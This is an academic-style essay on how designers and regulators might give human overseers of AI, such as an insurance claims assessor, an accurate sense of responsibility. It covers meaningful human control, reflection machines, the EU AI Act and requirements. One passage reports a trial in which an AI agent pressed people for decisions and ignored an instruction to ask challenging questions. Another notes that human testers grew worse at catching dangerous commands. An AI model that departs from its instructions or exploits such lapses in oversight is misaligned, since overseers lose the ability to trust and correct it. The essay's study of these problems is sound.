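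Private guilt over an insurer's message is different from a conviction in court. A defender of the message could also argue that the guilt is a small harm compared with the gain in safety. If a slightly exaggerated warning made a thousand drivers uneasy but saved one life a year, it would be hard to tell the survivor's family that the drivers' peace of mind mattered more.

That reply would be strong if the exaggeration saved lives that an honest warning could not, but the experiments don't show this. The burden also falls on the wrong people, because a conscientious assessor may lie awake over the message while a careless one learns to click past it. The Horizon postmaster Skirrow's case shows what can happen when a system's false messages reach someone already inclined to blame himself.

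The state can sometimes secure compensation for victims without requiring anyone to feel guilty. Under *strict liability*, a person must pay for certain kinds of harm even if they were not at fault, such as when their livestock damage a neighbour's property. Goetze argues that this can't settle who is *morally* responsible, because it deliberately avoids blame. That is an advantage for a victim who needs money, because the owner of an automated car can pay without having to believe that they did anything wrong.

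### What happens when users find out

Manipulation may stop working once people understand it. An assessor who knows there is no time to read the files will see that "You are personally responsible" can't be true for all of them. The assessor may then ignore the message even when it is true, as with the surgeon's letter, which an assessor could have found with a minute's reading. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts added up, which suggests that repetition alone can weaken a warning.

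But some influences still work on people who know about them. People who set their watches five minutes fast may still hurry, although they know the real time. Most participants in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment presumably knew that the robot begging them not to switch it off was a machine, and nearly a third still left it on. An insurer could therefore reply that its message might work even on assessors who know what it is for.

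This answers the practical objection but strengthens the moral one. A user who knows the message is misleading but still feels guilty is worse off than one who can ignore it. Skirrow felt guilty even though he knew the Horizon losses weren't real. The watch is different because its owner set it and can set it back. If an assessor asked for stern reminders to resist the temptation to hurry, and could turn them off, the insurer would be helping the assessor rather than manipulating the assessor.

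### Relief for the people in charge

Making one person feel responsible can also help others escape blame. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave people stories about humans and machines in driving, medicine and the military. When participants blamed one of the two more, they blamed the other less. If the same happens between people, an assessor who accepts the blame for a refusal may reduce the pressure on the developer who could have prevented it.

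Kiener would reply that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided, so holding the assessor responsible need not make the developer less responsible. This is right about the responsibility people have, but Meier and colleagues studied the blame people assign, and people do seem to blame one party less when they blame another more. Fewer people would then ask about the developer's duty, even though it would remain the same.

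People already tend to blame the user too much. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers of partly automated cars for crashes those drivers could not reasonably have avoided. A company that tells such drivers they are always responsible reinforces this error and benefits from it.

An insurer that sincerely wanted everyone involved to feel responsible could send messages to all of them. The developer might see each wrongful refusal the model recommended, and the manager might see how many files went unread because of the daily target. If the insurer sends a message only to the assessor, it can hardly defend this by saying that holding one person responsible doesn't make others less responsible.

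### Honest reminders

It would be a mistake to conclude that designers should never try to affect how responsible people feel. A person who feels too little responsibility has a false belief or a blind spot, and correcting it is no more manipulative than telling a driver that their lights are off. The difference between an honest reminder and a manipulative one lies mainly in what it leads the user to believe. The insurer's possible messages illustrate this:

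| Message to the assessor | What it leads the assessor to believe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "You are personally responsible for every decision in this queue." | That a good assessor could have checked them all | Manipulative, as there is time for only forty |
| "Your name is on this refusal." | That the decision was mostly the assessor's | True, but misleading if the system made most of the decision |
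| "The system often gets claims from people over 80 wrong. You have time to open this file." | That the file needs checking and the assessor can check it | Honest, if the time is really there |
| "You approved this refusal without opening the file." | That the assessor skipped a step | Honest, if the assessor had time to open it |

The second message is entirely accurate but can still mislead by leaving out everyone else. The fourth becomes misleading if the insurer shows it to an assessor who has no reading time left that day, because it then presents a shortage of staff as a personal failing.

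Emotional messages are harder to judge. "A family is waiting for this decision" is true, and people who work through a screen can easily forget it. The reminder makes a real duty vivid if the assessor has time to read the file, but otherwise it only adds distress. A photograph of the family would be more effective but riskier, since it might lead the assessor to favour appealing families over others with equally good claims.

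A designer who is unsure about a message can imagine adding the reason for showing it. An honest reminder would be stronger if it added, "We show you this because the system makes mistakes that you can catch." Adding "We show you this because assessors who feel guilty work harder" to the insurer's original message would ruin it, or at least give the assessor good reason to resent it.

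## What design requirements have been proposed?

Most proposed design requirements concern what people can do and what they know, because even an accurate reminder of responsibility is little use to an assessor who has no time to open the file. A few also concern whether people recognise their duties or want to carry them out. Some requirements apply to the person using the machine, and others to its developers or the organisation that bought it.

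### Tracking and tracing

The idea of *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 argued that humans, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed, but they lacked a detailed account of what makes control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to give one that engineers could design for.

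Some researchers argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but has too little information and too few options to direct it. Even a person who greatly affects the outcome can lack meaningful control, for example because they misjudge what the system can do. Blaming such a person may be unfair, and it may fail in court because criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

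Their account adapts a 1998 theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control their actions by being able to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from a person's own actions to actions carried out through a machine. They propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
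- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that this person must have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system. They explain tracking with a thermometer, whose mercury rises with the temperature but not with the humidity. Similarly, the insurer's system tracks a concern for paying valid claims if its recommendations change with the evidence that a claim is valid but not with irrelevant facts such as the claimant's age. An auditor could test for the effect of age by submitting the same claim twice, with the claimant's age listed first as 45 and then as 84.

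Tracing is harder to check, because the auditor would have to find the right person and establish what they understand. One such person is enough, so a system can satisfy tracing if its developer understands it and its weaknesses, even if none of the assessors do. The user doesn't need to operate the controls either, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that highly autonomous machines can and should remain under human control. A driverless car could therefore satisfy both conditions whether its passenger rightly feels no responsibility for the driving or wrongly feels a great deal, because the conditions concern control and knowledge, not the passenger's feelings.

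### Four properties for engineers

Engineers who try to apply the tracking and tracing conditions face difficult questions, such as whose reasons count and how a system is supposed to recognise a moral reason. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make the conditions more practical by proposing four properties that a system of people and AI should have.

They call the first requirement a *moral operational design domain*. Carmakers already specify an operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car's automation can work. The moral version also specifies where the system *ought* to work. A hammer can be used as a weapon, for instance, but its acceptable use is driving nails. The researchers admit that the moral boundaries will stay blurred, partly because people disagree about them, and that people may decide not to use AI at all in some contexts.

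The people and the AI also need compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. A driver and a car that each act as if the other were in control have incompatible ones. The remaining properties are the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability, and a set of links between the system's actions and people who know they are responsible. The insurer could apply and check the four properties like this:

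| Property | What the insurer would have to do | What it targets | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | State which claims the system may handle, and keep it to them | Control and knowledge | Submit test claims from outside the limits |
| Compatible representations | Tell assessors where the system does badly, and design it around how much they can read | Knowledge | Ask assessors to predict its errors, and compare their answers with the records |
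| Ability and authority | Give assessors time to read the files they answer for | Control | Time how long a proper reading takes |
| Links to responsible people | Make sure that developers, managers and assessors know what they answer for, and record their decisions | Knowledge, and perhaps the feeling | Question them, and trace a sample of refusals |

### Linking outcomes to people who know they are responsible

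Of the proposed requirements, links to responsible people come closest to addressing the sense of responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe two such links, one running forward from a decision and the other backward from an outcome.

The **forward link** requires that anyone making a decision with moral implications be aware that they are morally responsible for it, even if the AI carries it out. This applies to decisions about designing, deploying and using a system. The developer who released the insurer's model despite its poor results for people over 80 should therefore have known, when releasing it, that they were morally responsible for that decision. The requirement is based on the knowledge condition of moral responsibility, so it concerns what people know when they decide, not how they feel afterwards.

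The **backward link** requires that for any consequence of the system's actions, someone can readily identify the human decisions that led to it. If the insurer wrongly refuses an 84-year-old's claim, staff should be able to use its records to trace the refusal to the assessor's click, the developer's decision to release the model, and the manager's decision to set a target of 200 claims a day. An auditor could test this by picking 20 refusals at random and asking staff to trace them. Such records could also correct a mistaken sense of responsibility. An assessor who sees all three decisions has less reason to think the refusal was theirs alone, and a developer who sees them has less excuse for thinking they had no part in it.

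Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that these links require more than tracing originally did. Even if everyone acted responsibly and with full awareness, a missing record would break the backward link. They suggest logging all relevant human decisions and documenting how each design choice relates to the values at stake. The system can also prompt awareness. In one of their examples, an automated car detects an accident, pulls over and reminds the driver of the duty to help any victims. This reminder is honest by the standard applied to the insurer's messages, because the driver has the duty and can act on it.

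An organisation could satisfy the forward link on paper by having its developers sign a statement that they are responsible. Their signatures would show that they had seen the statement, but not that they understood what they were responsible for. A better test would be to ask developers whom the system might harm and what they could do about it. Strictly speaking, exaggerating someone's responsibility can't satisfy the requirement, because nobody can be aware of a responsibility they don't have. But a developer can be aware of their responsibility and not care about it.

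### How far the properties go

According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks any of their four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system could have all four and still fall short. Each property is a matter of degree, and the paper gives no thresholds because how much is enough depends on the context. The properties also don't translate directly into design guidelines.

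Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Suppose the insurer's managers want to refuse valid claims from people who are unlikely to appeal, and the system reliably does so. The system would respond closely to the managers' reasons, and they would fully understand what it was doing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that people can knowingly use a system they control for unethical ends, so they treat control as one design objective among several.

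In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) found that the concept still lacked sufficiently explicit guidelines for safety-critical systems, and that researchers' interpretations of it seemed to be diverging. Calvert describes one attempt to score how much meaningful control each person involved in automated driving can exert. A score would make systems easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide what score is high enough.

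Calvert also reviews "if–then" rules that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for autonomous weapons. Under these rules, how humans must control a weapon depends on its mission, location and way of working. Humans might have to confine it to a set area, monitor it constantly or make every critical decision themselves. Compliance with such rules is much easier to check than awareness. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want a human to act as an "accountability attractor", a role they pair with that of a "fail-safe actor", who can prevent the harm. Without enough control, an accountability attractor would be a moral crumple zone by design.

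Another framework in Calvert's review focuses on the weapon's operator and leaves out the other people who influence the weapon. Such a framework could show that an operator feels too much responsibility, but not that a designer or commander feels too little.

### What happens when researchers measure the properties

The simulator study by George and colleagues, in which a car silently steered towards a motorcyclist, also tested whether the properties can be measured. After each automated drive, participants rated statements from 1 to 10. Three covered whether they and the car understood each other and worked towards the same goal, and one covered whether they had enough control. The statement for the links to responsible people was "I felt responsible for the driving task when I was using the automated vehicle".

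As predicted, the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other on the steering wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The results for responsibility are more tentative because they come from the study's exploratory analysis. When the automation steered alone until the driver took over, drivers whose peak force on the wheel was higher tended to feel more responsible, and drivers who had more conflict with the automation tended to feel less responsible.

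George and colleagues recognise that "responsible" could refer to a driver's role, their causal contribution or their conduct. They asked only one question about it, to avoid confusing or influencing people, and relied on later written answers for more detail. The rating therefore can't distinguish a driver who was *aware* of a real responsibility, as the forward link requires, from one who mistakenly felt to blame for the car's failure to detect the motorcyclist, since either could have given a ten.

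Suryana's doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), which includes this experiment, concludes that data on drivers' behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking but can't establish tracing. For example, a steering log records when a driver turned the wheel, but not whether they understood why they had to. Anyone checking compliance would also need to question people.

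One of the propositions accompanying the dissertation claims that the only way to keep a human operator feeling responsible during automated driving is to make sure they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. Delft's doctoral candidates put forward such propositions for debate, so this is not a finding. If it is true, a carmaker can't offer a level 2 driver both complete relaxation and a lasting sense of responsibility. Showing the driver real hazards would be honest, since the driver is supposed to watch for them, but inventing hazards on a quiet road to maintain that sense of responsibility would be deceptive.

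### When people don't know their duties, or don't act on them

Active responsibility concerns the values that people should promote and the harms they should prevent in the future. Requiring people to be aware of their responsibility addresses only part of what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the *active responsibility gap*, since people may know their duties but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them.

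Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate a lack of awareness with the example of an IT company manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable. Because of her education or her industry's culture, she also believes that it isn't her job to limit the harm they may do to people's privacy, well-being or political freedom. Engineers can be in a similar position if they are unsure whether to act as scientists, technicians or business people, because each role has different goals.

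Their other example is a group of soldiers with a new AI weapon who know that they must obey international law. They use the weapon illegally anyway, because they have had too little training or haven't learned to resist pressure from their superiors. Telling these soldiers that they are responsible would not give them any new information.

The insurer could have both problems. Its manager may honestly believe that only the assessors are responsible for whether refusals are sound. An assessor may know that a file needs opening but leave it closed for fear of missing the daily target. Telling the manager how the target affects the quality of decisions might change how the manager sees the job. The same information would only frustrate the assessor, who needs a lower target or some protection from penalties for missing it.

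Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "solutionism", the belief that a new technical or legal tool can close responsibility gaps by itself. They propose designing whole organisations, not just machines, for meaningful human control. They also value the ordinary practice of asking one another for reasons, because people who expect questions tend to be more aware of their effect on others and more motivated to prevent harm. An organisation could hold regular meetings where engineers discuss what their system is for and whom it might hurt. An auditor could easily confirm that the meetings took place, but would find it much harder to establish whether they motivated anyone.

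### Machines that ask questions

Even a user who knows their duty and has time to carry it out may accept whatever the machine recommends. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of this tendency. In *weak* automation bias, the user follows the machine without looking at available evidence against it, which resembles negligence. In *strong* automation bias, the user sees that evidence and still defers to the machine. The paper excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload. An assessor who has no time to open a file is therefore not biased in either sense, and a design that treats them as biased addresses the wrong problem.

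Deferring to automated systems can lead to serious mistakes. In a 1992 flight simulation, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did. With a traditional checklist, 25% made that mistake.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deference also defeats the purpose of having a human involved. They imagine a radiologist who knows that a patient has smoked heavily and has a lung nodule with irregular edges, both warning signs, but sends the patient home because the system classifies the nodule as harmless. If the patient asks why, "the system is usually right" is not a good enough answer, because the radiologist's job was to consider the reasons that applied to this patient.

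To make such deference harder, they recommend *reflection machines*, which require the user to answer questions about a recommendation before acting on it. The machine might ask what supports the recommendation, whether another interpretation is possible, or what the system could have overlooked. It directly targets the user's reasoning, but Jovchevski and colleagues hope it will also lead users to take "deliberative ownership" of their decisions.

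They also recommend *defeaters*, which are signals that a particular output may be wrong. Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman developed this idea in a 2025 proposal for making operators better able to contest a system's decisions. An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the data or process behind an output, and a *rebutting* defeater gives evidence against the output itself. The insurer's system could use both:

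| Kind of defeater | What the assessor might see |
|---|---|
| Undercutting | "A software update changed the dates on this policy last week." |
| Rebutting | "The file contains a surgeon's letter that supports this claim." |

A defeater can change how responsible users are, not just how responsible they feel. An assessor who approved a refusal because of swapped dates had no way to know about the error. If the screen had displayed the undercutting defeater, the assessor could have known, and approving the refusal without checking would have been negligent. Defeaters could therefore become a way to shift blame. If the insurer displays 100 of them a day and gives the assessor no time to investigate, it will have a record of warning the assessor, who will look more culpable without having gained any useful control.

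An auditor could check a defeater by feeding the system known errors and counting how many it flags. Checking whether users think about the flags is harder. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that users may come to treat defeaters and reflection machines as formalities, and that too many defeaters may overload them. Reflection machines are unsuitable when decisions take seconds.

Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that a good reflection machine would ask unpredictable follow-up questions and respond to the substance of an answer, so that users couldn't just click through it. Users might also defer to the reflection machine as they deferred to the original system. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is smaller, because a reflection machine asks questions and doesn't present its output as fact.

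Answering questions takes time, however. If the assessor spent one minute answering a question about each of the 200 claims, the remaining 280 minutes of the eight-hour day would be enough to read 23 files properly instead of 40. If the machine asked only about the 40 claims that look odd, the assessor could read 36. A reflection machine that questions every decision could therefore make users more thoughtful but less well informed.

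### Do these designs work?

Tests of related designs are somewhat encouraging. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. But people liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably reject them. Explanations of the AI's reasoning seem less dependable. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which such explanations failed to stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made the problem worse.

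Reducing over-reliance does not necessarily give users a more accurate sense of responsibility. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, observe that researchers rarely test whether designs of this kind preserve users' sense of agency, and usually measure trust, reliance or satisfaction instead. In 2025 they were collecting data for an experiment that would measure sense of agency, with medical students and clinicians diagnosing ten written cases. For five cases, an AI system recommends one diagnosis. For the other five, participants judge between two diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument. Some participants receive both diagnoses from a single system, and others from two rival systems.

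After each set of cases, participants complete a 22-item questionnaire on how far the system influenced them, whether the decisions felt like their own and how responsible they feel. The driving study had a single question on responsibility, but this questionnaire has several items, including being fully responsible for the outcome, being prepared to defend a decision to an outside reviewer, and bearing any legal liability. A doctor could sensibly agree with some of these and reject others, so averaging the answers might hide the most useful information. The questionnaire also measures only how responsible people feel, so if scores rise, the researchers will still need to work out whether the doctors felt too little responsibility before.

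Everyone in the experiment sees the single recommendations first, so practice or fatigue could also affect the comparison, as Fregosi and colleagues point out.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes how such a design went wrong in a randomised trial of an AI agent that guided people's reflection. The agent was instructed to obtain a decision at each step, and it asked again when people hesitated. People reported more doubt afterwards the more often it demanded a decision. One participant would have liked to reflect on other jobs but "had to choose one direction". People who answered the same questions in a journal were not harmed in this way. The agent was also instructed to ask gently challenging questions, but it almost never did.

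The repeated demands may not have caused all of the doubt, since people who were already unsure would have hesitated more and so been asked more often. But the comparison with the journal suggests that having an agent ask the questions made a difference. The trial didn't directly test reflection machines, because people were making their own choices rather than checking a machine's advice. Still, it weakens the argument that an agent is fairly safe if it only asks questions, because questions can also put pressure on people. It also shows why auditors should read an agent's actual questions as well as its instructions. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* recommends limiting how many decisions an agent may demand.

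### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. In his 2024 talk *Promoting Decision-Making Autonomy Through Reflection*, on how to adjust people's reliance on machine recommendations, Simon Fischer highlights this last requirement. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

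These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention deciding claims. The insurer might therefore argue that Article 14 will never apply to its system.

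Article 14 does not require anyone to feel responsible. An overseer can be aware of automation bias, a common human weakness, without feeling answerable for any decision. An inspector could confirm within minutes that a system has a working override, and could check training records and staffing levels. The provider would not be in breach if an overseer met every condition on the list but felt that the machine was responsible for all the decisions.

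Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what would make oversight of this kind effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that the overseer needs four things:

| Condition | What it means for the insurance assessor | Nearest duty in Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient causal power | The assessor can change a decision | Being able to override or stop the system |
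| Suitable access to knowledge | The assessor can find out whether a refusal is sound | Being able to understand the system and interpret its output |
| Self-control | The assessor can choose a course of action and follow it through, even late in the day | Remaining aware of over-reliance, in part |
| Fitting intentions | The assessor wants to catch wrongful refusals, not just to clear the queue | None |

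Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, but that effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. On this view, giving someone the power and knowledge to oversee a system makes them responsible but doesn't ensure they do the job well. For example, an assessor who cares only about finishing by five o'clock could be fully responsible for a wrongful refusal without being an effective safeguard against it.

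A sense of responsibility could give an assessor the missing intention, but so could other motives. The insurer could test its assessors by secretly adding known errors to the queue, much as Anthropic's researchers swapped in dangerous commands. If an assessor with enough time caught most of the errors, that would be good evidence of effective oversight, but it wouldn't show whether the assessor felt answerable to the families, took pride in careful work or was afraid of failing the next test.

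## Why is it hard to specify that the right people should feel appropriately responsible?

Since the law doesn't require anyone to feel responsible, an insurer that wanted this would have to write its own requirement. To an engineer, a requirement is a statement of what a system or an organisation *shall* do, written so that a tester can check it. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) takes its criteria for a good requirement from an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, including that it should be complete, feasible and verifiable. It is very hard to write a requirement about feelings that meets all of these criteria, though meeting one is easy.

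### "The assessor shall feel responsible"

An engineer could satisfy this requirement in an afternoon by putting a banner above each claim that reads "You are responsible for this decision." The assessor would still have 2 minutes and 24 seconds per claim and see the same summary on the screen. If the banner worked, the assessor would feel responsible for all 200 claims a day, including the 160 they don't have time to read. The developer and the manager could still feel no responsibility, because the requirement doesn't cover them.

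A tester can't observe whether someone feels responsible, so they would probably check for the banner instead. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes how inspectors might use checklists to enforce the EU's oversight rules. The items include whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has made the overseer aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. Such a checklist could easily include "The assessor has seen the banner."

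*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes how organisations turn a good principle, such as human control, into procedures, which developers then turn into prompts that operators must confirm. Operators may then keep formal responsibility but lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

### "Assessors shall rate their responsibility at 5 out of 7 or higher"

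A numerical requirement looks easier to verify. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a paper on AI assistance for people who report illegal content online, includes a questionnaire in which people rate the statement "I felt responsible for the outcomes of my reporting decisions" from 1 to 7. The insurer could adapt the statement and require a rating of at least 5.

Suppose the insurer has two other offices. Assessors in Leeds have 20 seconds per claim, and assessors in York have ten minutes, which is almost enough to read a file properly. If they judged their position accurately, the Leeds assessors might answer 2 and the York assessors 6, and the Leeds office would fail the requirement. The insurer could fix this by hiring 30 times as many assessors in Leeds, so that they had as much time per claim as those in York. It could also add a banner that made the Leeds assessors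 feel responsible for files they don't have time to read. Either remedy would meet the requirement equally well, and the banner is far cheaper.

A minimum also has no upper limit, so an assessor who lies awake every night and answers 7 would pass.

Nor does a rating of 5 have a fixed meaning. In Douer and Meyer's first experiment, in which students inspected factory items with an automated aid, the students also rated how responsible another person would be in the same situation:

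| Task | System | Rating of themselves | Rating of another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weak | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Hard | Weak | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Hard | Strong | 2.5 | 4.3 |

If the minimum rating were 5, the students would have failed in all four situations, while the other person would have passed in three. This difference may not mean that the students judged themselves more leniently, because their self-ratings combined three questions and their ratings of the other person came from one. Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of ratings before comparing them, since people may use the two scales differently, and the patterns were then nearly the same. Ratings like these can show that people feel more responsible in one situation than in another, but not what rating counts as "responsible enough".

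### "Everyone's rating shall match their warranted responsibility"

Under this version, Leeds could answer 2 and York should answer 6. It would also cover the developer and the manager. To check it, a tester needs two numbers for each person, one for how responsible they are and one for how responsible they feel.

The insurer has no neutral source for the first number. For an assessor who agrees with the system 99% of the time, the ResQu model gives a share of 8%, but on Kiener's account the same assessor can be fully answerable for a wrongful refusal. The insurer could pick one of these standards, but its choice would determine who passes. It could also ask a panel of managers to set the numbers, but the managers at the cheese factory held an operator largely responsible for a loss even though the operator's calculated share was zero. Douer and colleagues compare this to the *fundamental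 attribution error*, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. A panel with the same tendency would set the assessors' numbers too high.

Even if people agreed on how responsible someone should feel, the requirement would count some appropriate feelings as errors. Longo cites research on remote drone operators who feel "tragic remorse" although they broke no procedure and nobody had assigned them responsibility. Their remorse resembles the agent-regret of Williams's lorry driver. If such an operator rated their feeling of responsibility at 6 when the standard warranted a 1, a tester would record an error, even though the feeling might be a decent person's normal reaction to a death.

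The second number has to come from a questionnaire that measures the right thing. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) recommends writing the questions carefully, having experts review them, getting feedback from the kind of people who will answer them, and then testing them statistically. Short sets of questions about responsibility already exist. *The New Social Image* (2026), a study of how people see themselves and their colleagues when they work with AI, took three statements about accountability from a questionnaire for employees, and Douer and Meyer also used three questions.

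Both studies report a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the answers to a set of questions agree. If $k$ questions have equal variances and an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another, then

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Douer and Meyer report an alpha of 0.87, which three questions would have if their average correlation were 0.69. *The New Social Image* reports 0.80. Both are respectable, but a high alpha only shows that answers to the questions agree with one another. An insurer's three questions could have a high alpha and measure guilt, loyalty or fear of the next audit instead of responsibility.

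Even the ratings from Douer and Meyer's students depended more on how good the system seemed than on what the students contributed. If assessors respond the same way, the insurer could raise the assessors' ratings by making a good system look clumsy.

The insurer's questionnaire would also have consequences that a researcher's doesn't, so once assessors in Leeds learn that the correct answer is 2, they will write 2. Nyilasy and colleagues gave participants statements such as "I never cover up my mistakes", from a scale of *social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. The insurer could add such statements and distrust anyone who agreed strongly with all of them. This might catch people who exaggerate their virtues, but not someone who had learned which number the company wanted.

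### A version without the word "feel"

The engineer might now give up on feelings and write:

> The insurer must give assessors twelve minutes for each file they judge, access to the whole file, information about the system's known weaknesses, and authority to reject any recommendation without penalty. Every month, the insurer must send the developer a report on each wrongful refusal that the system recommended.

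Judging 200 files a day at this rate takes 40 hours, so the insurer would need five assessors instead of one, or would have to ask its one assessor to judge only 40 files a day. Either change would be large, but the insurer could easily see what it involves, and a tester could check every part of the requirement.

This version has good philosophical support. Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, argue that designers have a *meta-task responsibility*, a duty to make it possible for other people to do their own duties. If an official has to make the correct payments on Friday, other people must do what they can before Friday to ensure that the official will be able to. Designers therefore shouldn't build a system that prevents its users from meeting their obligations.

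The main case is a real one that resembles the insurance assessor's. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit applications for officials to check by hand. The officials saw a risk score but not why the model had flagged a family, and they couldn't decide whether to proceed with the check. The model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The authorities made families repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature, and the government eventually resigned over the scandal. An official who wanted to treat each family fairly had little independent basis for questioning the score, and a banner about responsibility would not have changed that. Seeing the reasons behind the score would have helped.

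Mao and colleagues propose a method for deriving requirements of this kind. An analyst first describes how often people can intervene in a system and how much of its reasoning they can see, then describes each person's authority and tasks. Some combinations reveal a gap, such as a reviewer who formally approves results that they have no authority to change. The analyst then writes requirements to close the gap. In the main example, a law firm uses AI to review contracts. The requirements, none of which mentions feelings, are that the system shall show its sources, its confidence and a summary of its reasoning, that a paralegal shall verify that evidence supports each change, and that a senior lawyer shall periodically audit the logs.

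In a test, 24 people, 17 of them students, each wrote requirements for one medical system with a standard method and for another with the new method. Independent experts gave the requirements written with the new method higher average scores on six of seven quality measures. Nobody has yet validated the method in an industrial project.

The law firm example also shows how a requirement about control can turn into a requirement about duties. The paralegal must verify every change but isn't guaranteed the time to do it. The method allows analysts to include workload, but the example leaves it out. If the insurer's engineer also left it out, the assessor would have a longer list of duties and still only 2 minutes and 24 seconds per claim.

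Even a careful list will have omissions. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* points out that a regulator could always specify more details, such as how long an overseer may work without a break. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) adds that people disagree about what skills, training and authority an overseer needs. The insurer can verify what the engineer has written, but the text no longer requires what the insurer originally wanted. An assessor with twelve minutes can still leave the file closed, and the developer can delete the monthly report unread.

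### More contributors than anyone can see

All these versions assume that the insurer knows who the right people are. But it may have bought its system from a company that adapted another company's model, which a third company trained on data that contractors labelled. Researchers call this the *problem of many hands*. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews with engineers which suggest that people in such a chain take responsibility only for the component they control and may ignore harm elsewhere. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another.

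Sometimes nobody in the chain knows about the danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says users may be unaware of a risk they are supposed to manage because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier doesn't know about it, or because it arises only when several suppliers' products work together. For example, a scanning program might write dates with the day first, while the insurer's model reads them with the month first. Each product would pass its own tests, but together they would turn an accident on 3 April into one on 4 March, before the policy began.

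Neither supplier made an obvious mistake in this example, and the assessor sees only an accident that seems to have happened before the policy began. Whoever connected the two products without testing them together is probably the most responsible, but they may never see the assessor's screen, so a banner or prompt on it may not reach them.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria are sensible, but applying them requires first identifying the parties. Porter and colleagues offer a way to diagram the network of people and institutions involved, and demonstrate it on a hypothetical collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. For each person or institution, the analyst marks the type of responsibility and what it is for, such as a decision, an omission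 or a consequence. Laws may miss some of the parties that such a diagram would include. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, but companies that make the tools AI agents use often fit none of its main roles.

Researchers also disagree about whether the responsible party has to be a person. Porter and colleagues hold that institutions can be morally responsible, though ultimately through their members. Sattlegger and colleagues hold that only individuals can be, including officials who answer for what their organisation did. If Porter and colleagues are right, some responsibility belongs to the insurer as a company, which can't feel anything. A requirement about feelings would therefore have to name particular employees, each of whom may have contributed very little.

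### Responsibility that changes during the day

A person's warranted responsibility may also change between breakfast and dinner. The assessor's day could look like this:

| Time | What happens | What the assessor can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | The system recommends, and the assessor decides | Choosing which files to open, and judging them well |
| Midday rush | The system settles small claims itself, and the assessor can reverse them for an hour | Noticing obvious mistakes among the settled claims |
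| Afternoon fault | The system is down, and the assessor reads files unaided | The whole judgement on each file |
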